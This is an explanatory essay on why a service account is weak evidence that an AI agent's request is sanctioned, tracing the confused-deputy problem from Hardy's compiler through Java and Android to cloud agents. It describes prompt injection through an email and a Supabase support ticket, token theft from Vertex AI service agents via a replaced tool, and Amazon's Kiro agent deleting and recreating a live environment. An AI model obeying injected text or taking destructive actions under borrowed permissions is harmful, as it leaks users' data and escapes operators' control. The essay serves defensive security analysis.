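# Caller identity as a trust signal when AI agents act through system accounts

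## What a tool learns from the identity of its caller

Most business software decides what a request may do based on its caller, the account under which the request reaches the service. A payroll database, for example, lets the finance department's account change salaries and lets an ordinary employee's account read one record. The caller used to be good evidence about the request itself because a known person or a fixed program used each account. It is weaker evidence when an AI agent uses the account. The agent chooses its actions as it goes, partly based on text that other people wrote, and its account often has far wider access than those people have.

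*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that make decisions and act "with limited human supervision" in pursuit of complex goals. Such a system is built around a large language model, which only produces text. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, which are functions that query a database, send a message or change a file. The model writes a request that names a tool and gives its arguments, the software runs the tool, and the model reads the result before it picks the next step.

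Suppose a company of 5,000 people has an agent that answers questions about pay. Alice, an employee, is allowed to read only her own pay record. The agent reaches the payroll database through a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. This account is allowed to read all 5,000 records because any employee might ask about their pay. When Alice asks what she earned in March, the database receives a request for her record from the service account, but the request doesn't have to identify her as the person asking.

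The database runs two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization determines whether that party may have what it asks for. In *Calculi for Access Control*, Abadi frames these as asking who says a statement and whether that principal is trusted on it. A principal is the person, organisation or program whose authority a request claims to carry. In the payroll example, both checks correctly pass because the service account is genuine and may read any record. They would also pass if Alice had asked for her colleague Bob's record.

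The same gap appears in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a separate program that sits between the agent and the database and holds the credentials, such as a token that grants specific access to whoever holds it. Huang, Dai and colleagues explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) that the systems behind an MCP server allow or refuse requests based only on the server's identity and have no information about which agent made the call, or why.

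### Hardy's compiler

The problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file there called STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

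Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing file, BILL, was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler's license permitted it, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Every check worked as designed. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user who ran it and some from its license, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks an authority induces the program to use its own. The license is an example of ambient authority, which means permissions that apply to every request a program makes, whatever the request's purpose.

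Hardy explains why the obvious repairs were inadequate. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to write there. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files. The output code had been correct until someone added the license. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state which authority it was using. That would have protected the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy's own remedy was capabilities, references that both identify an object and carry the permission to use it.

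*ACLs don't*, a later essay, generalizes the complaint. It argues that access control lists cannot give correct answers once more than two principals take part, because the necessary information does not survive from one message to the next. Alice, the agent and the database are already three principals. The agent is also a less predictable deputy than Hardy's compiler, which did one fixed thing with the file name. A model decides at run time which record to fetch, after reading whatever text is in its context.

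### A formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the idea into a condition that a program could test. They draw permissions as a graph. Users, agents, files and databases are nodes, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may access the second. Call the set of arrows R. An agent working for a user becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

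(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words, the user has no access, the agent has it, and the agent uses it for the user.

If Alice asks for Bob's record, the agent has an arrow to that record and she does not, so an agent that fetches it meets the condition for an attack. If she asks for her own record, she has an arrow to it, and the request is not an attack. This works only if each of the 5,000 records has its own node. Siu and colleagues' example, in which a user asks for every employee's salary, treats the HR database as a single node. That works for their request but not for Alice's, because with one node, either she may read every record or her request for her own counts as an attack.

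This kind of definition runs into a harder problem when applied to Hardy's compiler. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) applies a version that includes the cause: the user sends a request, and as a consequence the deputy exercises a privilege that the user lacks. Overwriting BILL fits, but so does writing to the statistics file, STAT, which Tymshare wanted the compiler to do. The user had no right to touch STAT, but the compiler did, and it wrote to the file because the user ran it. Similarly, if an employee asks a payroll agent for the company's average salary, the agent has to read records the employee isn't allowed to see, and the company may be quite happy to give out the answer. The difference is that the user chose BILL while the compiler's author chose STAT, and a permission graph doesn't record who chose the file.

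Siu and colleagues avoid this problem by saying that the agent should act only with the user's permissions, never its own wider ones. That seems a sensible default for pay records, though it stops users from getting average pay as well as from snooping on individuals' pay. Their framework also covers only one agent acting for one authenticated user, not chains of agents.

### Four questions inside one check

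A check on the caller tends to merge four questions:

1. Is the credential genuine?
2. Which program is using it now?
3. For whom is that program acting?
4. Whose text shaped the request?

A database can verify a token's signature and expiry date and be nearly certain that the right authority issued it, but these checks don't show which program holds the token. OAuth, the usual standard for giving programs limited access to an account, permits bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder. A thief's script with a copied token therefore looks the same to the database as the payroll agent. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, says that static API keys, the long-lived secrets that programs send in place of a password, also "do not prove identity". Some newer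 tokens work only for a program that also proves it holds a matching secret key, so a copy of the token is useless on its own.

The program behind a call can change even when nobody steals anything. Many MCP servers obtain authorization once and reuse it for later calls, whoever sends them. Huang and colleagues call this caller identity confusion. They traced the code of 6,137 MCP servers from each tool to the sensitive operation behind it, tested unclear cases with live calls, and found insecure authorization in 2,846 servers (46.4%). The count includes servers that never check authorization. An attacker would also have to reach the server over a network while it held a valid authorization, so the figure shows how common the weakness is but is only weak evidence of how often anyone exploits it.

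The database needs Alice's name from a trusted source to identify whom the agent is acting for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two arrangements. Under impersonation, the program acts under the user's identity, and the receiver gets only that identity. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the receiver can get both, for instance in a token that names both. A plain service account fits neither arrangement, because it identifies the agent to the database but not Alice.

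Even the names of the user and the program together don't identify the text that led to a call. Carol, the payroll manager, who may read all 5,000 records, asks the agent to summarize an email from outside the company. The email contains a prompt injection, text that the model follows as if it were an instruction, and the agent fetches the records and sends them to a stranger. The token is genuine, the right program holds it, and Carol is entitled to read every record the agent fetched.

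Writers disagree on whether to call Carol's case a confused deputy. Carol has access, so the case does not meet Siu and colleagues' condition, and they classify it separately. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) does use the term, with the explanation "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, also treat injection as a variant of the confused deputy. Their usage is closer to Hardy's, since the stranger who wrote the email lacks the authority that the agent exercised. They recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of provenance, the record of where each piece of content came from, and requiring a tool call to satisfy both.

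| Situation | Credential genuine? | Program using it | Acting for | Text that shaped the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for her own record | Yes | The agent | Alice | Alice's |
| Alice asks for Bob's record | Yes | The agent | Alice | Alice's |
| Carol asks for a summary of a hostile email | Yes | The agent | Carol | The email's author's |
| A thief uses a copied token | Yes | The thief's script | The thief | The thief's |

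A database that tests only the credential treats all four rows alike.

The last column is the hardest to fill in because it requires knowing which of the model's inputs worked as instructions and where those inputs came from. Siu and colleagues call identifying those inputs an open problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Outside text can also be something the user wants the agent to obey, as when a user says "follow this recipe" and a stranger wrote the recipe. They therefore count text as an injection only if it came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. Results they cite from AgentDojo, a test suite for such attacks, suggest that it is easier to test whether an action serves the task than where the text came from. An injection detector and a filter on the available tools, which they class as rough checks of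 whether an action serves the task, cut successful attacks by 86% and 88%. Methods that mark off outside text or repeat the user's prompt cut them by at most 28%. However, the detector also lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

The software that connects a model to its tools could do some of this checking, but Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that three widely available toolkits leave it to the application's developer. LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit all limit which tools a model can call, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a particular call are allowed. A call made for Alice could contain Bob's employee number and still pass, because the number is well formed. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, compares the values with lists that the operator writes and the model cannot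 alter. In tests it blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. One fixed list is enough when the value is a shop's single payout account. For pay records, the permitted value differs for each employee, so the operator would have to build the list from Alice's login at the start of each conversation, and the application would still need to know reliably whom the agent is acting for.

### How much the account is worth as evidence

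A trust signal is an observation that should change one's confidence that a request is sanctioned, meaning that someone entitled to make it did make it. The signal's strength is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the request is sanctioned divided by its probability if the request is not. Multiplying the prior odds that the request is sanctioned by this ratio gives the odds after the observation.

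Suppose 95% of sanctioned payroll requests come from the service account, but only 0.1% of unsanctioned ones do, because an outsider would have to steal the token first. A sanctioned request is then 0.95 / 0.001 = 950 times as likely as an unsanctioned one to come from that account. If 99 of every 100 requests are sanctioned, the odds that a request is sanctioned start at 99 to 1, and a call from the service account raises them to about 94,000 to 1. Now suppose text in an email can hijack the agent, so that half of all unsanctioned requests come from the account. The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and a call from the account raises the odds only to about 188 to 1.

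The weak signal raises the odds that a request is sanctioned from 99 to 1 to 188 to 1, which is less than double. If the account makes 10,000 requests a day, the weak signal lets through about 53 unsanctioned requests a day, while the strong signal lets through roughly one every nine days.

The credential is equally genuine in both cases. Stronger signatures would not change the 0.5, because a hijacked agent presents a real token. Routing every sanctioned request through the account would not help much either, since it would raise the ratio only from 1.9 to 2. The signal's value depends almost entirely on how rarely unsanctioned requests reach the account. Keeping the starting odds at 99 to 1 is also a little generous, since an agent that is easy to hijack will probably attract more attempts.

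Mellafe Zuvic reports a test that offers a rough check on the 0.5 figure. In it, 27 models read injected text disguised as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call at an average rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189, with one flagship at zero. These rates count attempts in a sandbox after the hostile text has already reached the model, so they don't measure the same quantity as the 0.5, but they would approximate it if outsiders usually gained access through injection. At 0.189 the ratio would be about 5, which is better than 1.9 but far below 950.

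### Three routes to a trusted identity

An agent can inherit credentials, which means it runs with an account, key or token that a platform, an operator or an engineer already had, and gets whatever access came with it. The payroll agent would be an example if the company had given it the reporting system's old account. NIST describes a more everyday case, in which people give an agent their own passwords or run it on their own computer under their own login. The credentials are genuine, but they give the agent more access than the task needs, and when the login is a person's, the agent also impersonates that person.

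Impersonating a user is a separate way to gain access when the tool receives the request under that user's name alone. The company could have the payroll agent connect to the database as Alice. The database would then apply its ordinary rules for Alice and block access to Bob's record. But this protection depends on an earlier check that the person typing is Alice. If the agent accepts an employee number as proof, anyone who knows Alice's number can read her pay, and the database can't detect the impersonation.

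The remaining route is through a trusted pipeline, a series of automated steps in which each step accepts the output of the one before. Suppose the payroll agent reads employees' emails about wrong bank details and passes corrections to a second agent, which updates the payment file. The second agent accepts the corrections because they come from the payroll agent's account, so a stranger with no account can change a payment by sending the payroll agent a convincing email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent to act for it, and observes that models are generally not trained to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

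## Checking the whole chain of callers in Java and Android

An obvious fix for the payroll pipeline is to check every caller in the chain, not only the immediate one. Java did this from the late 1990s for code running inside one process, and in 2011 researchers adapted the idea to apps on Android phones.

### Java stack inspection

Web browsers in the 1990s downloaded small Java programs called applets and ran them alongside the browser's own code. An applet needed Java's built-in libraries, but those libraries could also read files and open network connections, which an untrusted applet should not be able to do. The operating system could not distinguish the applet's requests from the browser's because both came from a single process, usually with all of the user's rights, much as requests to the payroll database all come from a single service account.

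*Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes the check that Netscape, Microsoft and Sun all adopted. It relies on the call stack, the record of procedures that have started but not yet finished. Each entry, or frame, belongs to a piece of code, and Java records who signed that code. Before a dangerous operation, the system searches the stack from the newest frame to the oldest. If it reaches a frame whose code lacks the required permission, it refuses the operation. If it first reaches a frame in which permitted code has explicitly enabled the permission, it allows the operation and stops searching. Enabling a permission therefore exempts the older frames from the check until the procedure that enabled it finishes.

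OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, a proposal from the project that maintains Java, contains a handy example. An application that may not read files asks Java's date library for the local time, and the date library has to read a time-zone file that comes with Java. With a file library doing the actual reading, there are three frames:

| Frame, newest first | May read files? | Nobody vouches | The date library vouches |
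|---|---|---|---|
| File library | Yes | Search continues | Search continues |
| Date library | Yes | Search continues | Search stops, read allowed |
| Application | No | Search stops, read refused | Search never gets here |

The refusal is a nuisance, since the application only needs the time. The date library can safely vouch for the read because the library's author chose the file. If the application could supply the file name, vouching would let the application read any file the library can read.

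A permission graph misses this distinction. Hardy's compiler could have vouched for its writes to the statistics file, whose name was built into the compiler, without vouching for its writes to a file the user named. Similarly, a payroll system could compute average pay with a fixed function that vouches for its own reading of all 5,000 records and returns only the average. But a programmer has to make this decision correctly everywhere it comes up.

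If every frame had the permission but none had enabled it, Sun and Microsoft allowed the operation. Netscape refused it, so under Netscape some code always had to enable the permission explicitly.

Wallach and Felten also sketched a version for calls between machines. The calling machine, identified by its cryptographic key, sends a description of its stack, and the receiver treats each entry as a statement by that machine. An untrusted machine gains nothing by inventing frames, because the strongest message it can send is its own approval, which the receiver disregards. But the receiver couldn't tell if a machine it trusts left an applet out of the description.

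### Code that has already returned

The stack contains only unfinished procedures, so checking it can miss code that influenced the current call. Suppose program A calls B, B returns a value, and A then calls C. By the time C runs, B's frame is no longer on the stack, although B's value may determine what C does.

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes a trusted program that asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file. The plug-in has no permission to delete anything, but it returns the name of a password file. Only trusted code is on the stack when the program requests the deletion, so the stack search allows it and the program deletes the password file.

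Abadi and Fournet argue against relying on the trusted program to check the name, because the program may be an old library whose author never considered the danger, and because it may be hard to tell which plug-in the library will call before the library runs.

Their remedy is history-based access control. Each piece of code has fixed static rights, which typically depend on where the code came from. The system also keeps a set of current rights, D. Whenever code with static rights S runs, the system updates the set:

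D ← D ∩ S

Suppose the trusted program starts with the rights to delete files and use the network, and the plug-in may only use the network. Running the plug-in reduces D to the network right. D stays that way after the plug-in returns, so the deletion fails. Stack inspection would have restored the deletion right when the plug-in returned.

Given the same static rights, the current rights under this scheme never exceed those under stack inspection. Switching an old program to it should therefore leave the program at least as secure, but may stop it from working. For example, if a program calls a plug-in to draw a chart and then deletes its own temporary file, the system refuses the deletion, even though the chart has nothing to do with the file. Abadi and Fournet describe the method as a "pragmatic approximation" to information-flow control, because it tracks which code has run but not where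 the data went. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann also note that the history-based check is safe but may block code that has proper authorization.

Programmers can restore lost rights with two constructs, Grant and Accept. Grant raises the rights for one block of code, much like vouching in Java. Accept restores rights after less trusted code has returned, and the programmer who uses it is responsible for checking the result. In the deletion example, the programmer would confirm that the returned name belongs to a temporary file before accepting it.

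Putting an Accept around every call to less trusted code would bring back stack inspection, including its gap. The scheme mainly changes the default, so that a careless programmer gets an unwanted refusal instead of an unwanted deletion. That seems the better way to fail, provided refusals are rare enough that programmers don't start accepting everything. Abadi and Fournet believed that existing libraries contained relatively few calls that would need an Accept, but they had not built the scheme into a full Java-like system, so they could not check.

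Java eventually abandoned stack inspection. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) explains that an application using a library needed the library's permissions as well as its own, unless the library's author had vouched for its callers in the right places. It was easier to grant every permission, and according to OpenJDK, most of the few applications that turned the mechanism on did that. More than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own, as the date library did. Java 24 disabled the mechanism, and Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* confirms that a later version will remove it.

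This is only partial evidence against checking the chain, because the mechanism was also slow and Java had dropped applets, the main reason the mechanism existed. But OpenJDK also objects that most current threats involve malicious data, which the mechanism is poorly equipped to stop. That objection would apply to a fast version too. A hostile document runs no code of its own, so it never has a frame on the stack. The email that hijacks Carol's agent is a threat of this kind.

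### Android apps that act for other apps

Android gives each app its own permissions, which in 2011 the user approved at installation. Apps can also send each other messages. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it, without involving the user in the decision. They call this permission re-delegation and treat it as a special case of the confused deputy.

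Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. Of these, 320 (37%) held permissions and had at least one entry point that any other app could use. They call these apps "at risk", a weaker claim than "vulnerable", because the entry point might not lead to anything privileged. An app could also check its callers while running, which the survey would miss. Such checks probably don't change the figure much, because only one of 50 randomly chosen apps with public entry points used one to protect those entry points.

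For stronger evidence, the researchers searched the code of the 16 preinstalled apps, 11 of which were at risk, for paths from a public entry point to a protected function. They built attacks to test these paths. The attacks exploited 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 apps, with no visible sign to the user. The search tool couldn't follow every kind of call, so it probably missed other vulnerabilities.

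When a user pressed the button to turn off WiFi in Android's Settings app, one part of the app sent a message to another part, which did the switching. The receiving part accepted the same message from any app, so an app with no relevant permissions could switch WiFi, Bluetooth and GPS tracking on or off. A similar flaw in the Desk Clock app let an unprivileged app make it sound an alarm and vibrate until the user killed the process. In both cases, Android checked the app that made the final call and allowed the call because that app had the permission.

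Felt and colleagues' defence, IPC Inspection, moves the check into the operating system (IPC stands for inter-process communication). When app R sends a message to app D, the system cuts D's permissions, P(D), to those that both apps hold:

P(D) ← P(D) ∩ P(R)

Suppose a game may use only the internet, while Settings may use the internet and switch WiFi. If the game messages Settings, Settings keeps only the internet permission while it handles the message, so its attempt to switch WiFi fails. Going through a third app doesn't help the game, because that app loses its WiFi permission before it can pass the message on. To keep the user's own session working, Android handles the message in a separate copy of Settings with reduced permissions. The prototype stopped all the attacks the team had found.

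The rule resembles history-based access control, with two deliberate differences. First, apps can't restore their own permissions, because Felt and colleagues expected that developers would otherwise do so in every error handler. Second, a reply to a request doesn't reduce anyone's permissions, so the trick with the password file would still work.

They left that gap open because closing it would have broken legitimate apps. Beer Cloud, for instance, called a separate barcode-scanning app to identify a beer, then sent the result and the user's location to a server to find bars that served it. The scanner had no location permission. If its reply had reduced Beer Cloud's permissions, Beer Cloud could not have sent the location.

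Even without that rule, Beer Cloud would have needed permission to use the camera, which it never touched itself, or the scanner would have lost the camera while working for it. The scanner already asked the user before doing anything privileged, so the change would have added no security there. ScrobbleDroid, an app that posted the songs a user had played, would have needed four more permissions to keep communicating with the music player, including some that the player's service didn't use. Intersecting permissions pushes developers to request more of them, and each extra permission weakens the rule. Java had run into the same problem.

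Felt and colleagues suggest that the phone could instead prompt the user, when the request is made, to decide whether the two apps may use the camera together, but they did not build this prompt. It would suit Beer Cloud, but not a payroll agent that answers thousands of questions a day with nobody watching.

Intersection works best when the deputy has no reason to do more than its caller could, as with Settings and the game, and badly when the deputy exists to do more, as with the scanner. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* describes a later design that links the messages between apps so that the system can verify the whole chain of calls. The design also controls access to files and local sockets, which two cooperating apps could use to bypass the message system.

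### Handing over the right itself

All of these checks are meant to identify who is behind a request. Hardy's capabilities, which are references that carry their own permission, make this unnecessary. An access control list is attached to a resource and names the accounts that may use it, whereas a capability is held by the program that will use the resource. Hardy's version of the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file can't supply a capability for it, so the compiler doesn't need to decide whether to allow the request.

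*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are more than two ways of storing the same table of which accounts may use which resources. With an access list, a program needs a separate way to name a resource, such as a file name, and anyone can learn a name and pass it on. The name can then come from one party and the permission from another, which is how Hardy's user destroyed the billing file. A capability both names a resource and grants permission to use it, so the two are passed on together.

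Miller and colleagues accept the long-standing criticism that nobody can literally take a capability back, but they describe a way to get the same result. Suppose Carol wants an auditor to read the pay records for a month. She creates a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the records, and gives the auditor a capability to the forwarder only. When the month is over, she switches the forwarder off and the auditor's capability stops working. If the auditor has shared it with an assistant, the assistant loses access too. Carol has to set this up before she grants access, and she needs a different forwarder for each person she might want to cut off separately.

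In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, Jerry Leichter complained that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering each objection with an extension to the model (quoted in Frantz, 2015). The complaint seems unfair about the forwarder, at least, since Redell had described it in 1974.

The other standard objection is that capabilities leak. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues (1997), in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*, argued that two programs that can exchange references can share capabilities without the system's involvement, so every program that receives a capability must protect it. Miller and colleagues answer that a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach, so an administrator can leave a distrusted program unconnected. Many capability systems also distinguish capabilities from data, so two programs can exchange text without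 being able to exchange rights.

That answer depends on the system keeping capabilities separate from data. Miller and colleagues accept that the objection holds where a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. An OAuth bearer token is a string of characters, so an agent that can write an email can put the token in it. Bearer tokens carry rights, as capabilities do, but lack the protection against leaks that Miller and colleagues rely on.

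Capabilities don't rule out confused deputies either. Felt and colleagues rejected them for Android partly because a badly written app could use its own capabilities where it should have used its caller's. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked other capability designers whether anyone had proved such confusion impossible. William Leslie replied that it was easy to create, because a deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capability systems differ fundamentally, and that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack.

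The payroll agent's service account is similar to Leslie's table, since the requester picks a record by employee number. In a capability design, Alice's login would supply a capability to her own record, and the agent would hold no others while working for her. Carol would also be safer, because her request to summarize an email would give the agent access only to that email, so the text inside it couldn't make the agent fetch pay records. Somebody would still have to decide which capabilities each request should carry, and that can be hard to know before the agent starts work if the request is in ordinary English.

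## Agents that inherit a platform's, an operator's or an engineer's credentials

It is much easier to skip that decision and run the agent with existing credentials, which may belong to the cloud platform that hosts the agent, the operator of a database or the engineer who starts the agent. An agent can also find a credential that nobody meant to give it.

### Google's service agents

Companies can build and run AI agents on Vertex AI, a Google Cloud platform. Each customer keeps its files, databases and programs in a project, and Google's own services need some access to it. To provide that access, Google Cloud creates and manages service accounts called service agents. A service agent is an account and needn't have anything to do with AI. One, for example, lets Google's logging service save logs in a customer's storage. Google gives many service agents their permissions automatically, and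 its console leaves these accounts off the permissions page unless an administrator ticks a box.

A service agent's account is good evidence about a request when only Google's code uses it. But a Vertex AI agent contains code that the customer wrote or downloaded, and by default this code also runs under a service agent's account.

*Double Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how much such code could reach. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that fetched the service agent's token from the metadata service, an internal address where programs on a cloud machine can get credentials for the machine's account. The token let them make requests as the service agent.

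| Resource | Result with the service agent's token |
|---|---|
| Files in the customer's Cloud Storage | The researchers could list and read all of them |
| Google's private repositories of Vertex AI software | They could list the contents and download packaged programs |
| The Google-run project that hosted the agent | They could read deployment files, including the agent's packaged code |
| A restricted Google storage area named in those files | Google refused access |
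| Gmail, Calendar and Drive | The token's scopes covered them, but by default the account had no permission to use them |

A request succeeds only if the token's scopes cover the Google service and the account has permission for the action there. Customers could not edit the scopes, so only the account's lack of permission kept these agents out of a company's email.

Google refused the researchers when they tried to open the private repositories with ordinary customer accounts, but let them in with the service agent's token. The identity check failed because Google treated the service agent's account as a sign that its own software was calling, when anyone who could deploy an agent could make the same call.

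Unit 42 started with permission to deploy an agent, and someone with that permission may already be able to read the project's files. The greater danger is probably that a company deploys a ready-made agent written by a stranger, and the agent's code gets the same access.

### From a low-privileged user to a service agent

Two months earlier, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had shown in *Double Agent* two ways that a user with few permissions could also gain a service agent's identity.

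The first needs only permission to update an existing agent. The user replaces one of the agent's tools with their own code. The next time anyone's request triggers the tool, the code runs as the service agent and can fetch the service agent's token. Shparaga and Hasson hid their code in a currency converter. The token let them read the project's stored files, every chat session, and the "memories" that agents had saved from earlier conversations. An update normally passes through a storage area, but a public one in another account also worked, so the user needed no storage permissions.

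This meets Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy, because the user can't read the files, the agent can, and the agent uses its access on the user's behalf. The language model only has to call a tool it would have called anyway, so no one has to fool it.

The second route involves Ray, a software library for spreading large computations over many machines. Google's console showed users with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role a link that opened a command line on the Ray cluster's main machine, with full administrator rights. From there the user could get the token of a different service agent and use it to read and write stored files, as well as data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. This service agent also had permission to issue tokens for other accounts, but the narrow scopes on its token blocked that. In Unit 42's test, the scopes were broad, and the damage was limited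 by missing permissions instead.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", although it passed their report to its product team. This answer has some merit for the first route, because permission to replace an agent's code is permission to run code, and an administrator who grants it should expect the new code to get the old code's access. Google had also documented that access. In July 2025, its Japanese page on access control, *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御*, already listed read access to all of a project's Cloud Storage and BigQuery data among the permissions of Vertex AI's service agents. But the answer is hard to defend for the second route, since few administrators would expect a "Viewer" to get full control of a machine.

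### Google's alternatives to the default account

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also confirmed that the service agent could not alter the packaged programs in Google's repositories, so an attacker could not use the stolen token to plant code in other customers' agents. Its main advice was "Bring Your Own Service Account", which means attaching an account the customer creates and controls.

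A company could then let its payroll agent read one folder instead of every file in the project. The developer who deploys the agent also needs explicit permission to use the chosen account, which Shparaga and Hasson did not need for the default one. Hostile code inside the agent could still do everything the account is allowed to do, so the benefit depends on how carefully the company picks the permissions. An account shared by several agents needs enough access for all of them.

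The advice also helps only customers who follow it, because agents still used the Google-managed service agent by default in June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. The same page recommends a newer option, agent identity, which gives each agent its own account. That account starts with permission to write logs, call models, and use the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes, but not to read the project's files.

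Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes two further protections. Google ties each token to a certificate held where the agent runs, so a copied token fails elsewhere. When an agent acts for a user, the logs identify both the agent and the user. But Google Cloud acknowledges that with service agents it can be "hard to tell" from the logs whom the account acted for and why, though some service agents record the original user. In its comparison with service accounts, Google Cloud also notes that developers can't create long-lived keys for an agent identity.

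Tying the token to a certificate wouldn't stop Shparaga and Hasson's replaced tool from making requests itself, because that code already runs where the certificate can be used. The smaller set of permissions helps more in that case.

### A database key that bypasses row rules

A database operator can create the same problem even when a platform's defaults don't. Supabase hosts databases for app developers and offers row-level security, a set of rules for who may read or change each row of a table. For example, a rule could let Alice read only her own row of a payroll table. A key for a role called service_role bypasses these rules by design.

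In 2025, General Analysis demonstrated how a coding agent with this access can leak private data. In its scenario, quoted in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025), a developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor accesses the database through Supabase's MCP server under service_role. One ticket, written by a customer, contains a prompt injection. Cursor follows the injected instructions, reads private data and writes it into the ticket, where the customer can see it.

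Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, sets out the three roles involved:

| Person or program | Database role | What the role may do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | anon | Create their own tickets and messages |
| Support worker | support | Read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | service_role | Read or change any table |

The database received a valid key and queries that the key's role was allowed to run. The queries did not show that a customer had chosen which table to read. Tymshare's operating system likewise received no indication that a user had chosen the billing file. The developer could have requested the same data, so this case is like Carol's email.

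The ticket's instructions were dangerous only because of the agent's role. An agent with the support worker's role could have read the same ticket and followed its instructions, but the database would have blocked access to the sensitive tables.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts the risk but disputes parts of the story. The company knew of no customer whose data had leaked this way, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not that it is common. Supabase also denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it describes as "fully enforced", but adds that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both statements can be true because the rules exempt service_role, so data can leak through that role even when the rules are enforced.

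Supabase had already tried to make the model more cautious by wrapping query results in warnings not to obey any commands inside them. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers meant to detect dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

Restricting the agent's access works more predictably. Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user that cannot write. This would have stopped the agent from copying private data into the ticket, but the agent could still have read the data and leaked it through any other tool that sends messages out. Many MCP clients also ask the user to approve each tool call, which helps until the user tires of reading the requests and approves everything.

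Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of real customers. Developers can use a test copy or anonymized data instead. This is good advice, but the people who most need protection are those who have no separate test system and work on the live database. Supabase itself observes that many people who build apps with AI work this way.

Supabase also plans an MCP server that uses the database's existing permissions and row-level rules, which would address the identity problem more directly. An agent connected that way could follow instructions in a hostile ticket and still get only the rows that its user may see. A developer who needs to read everything would remain exposed. For such cases Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design that separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that decides what to do.

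### The Kiro outage

The best-known dispute about an agent with an engineer's permissions concerns Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, and a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. It involved no attacker or hostile document.

The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. As The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes it, engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Such changes would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it.

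Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts.

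The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false" and later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests, since both say an agent worked with an engineer's permissions. If Amazon's explanation is complete, a correctly configured role would have prevented the outage whether an agent or a script was using it.

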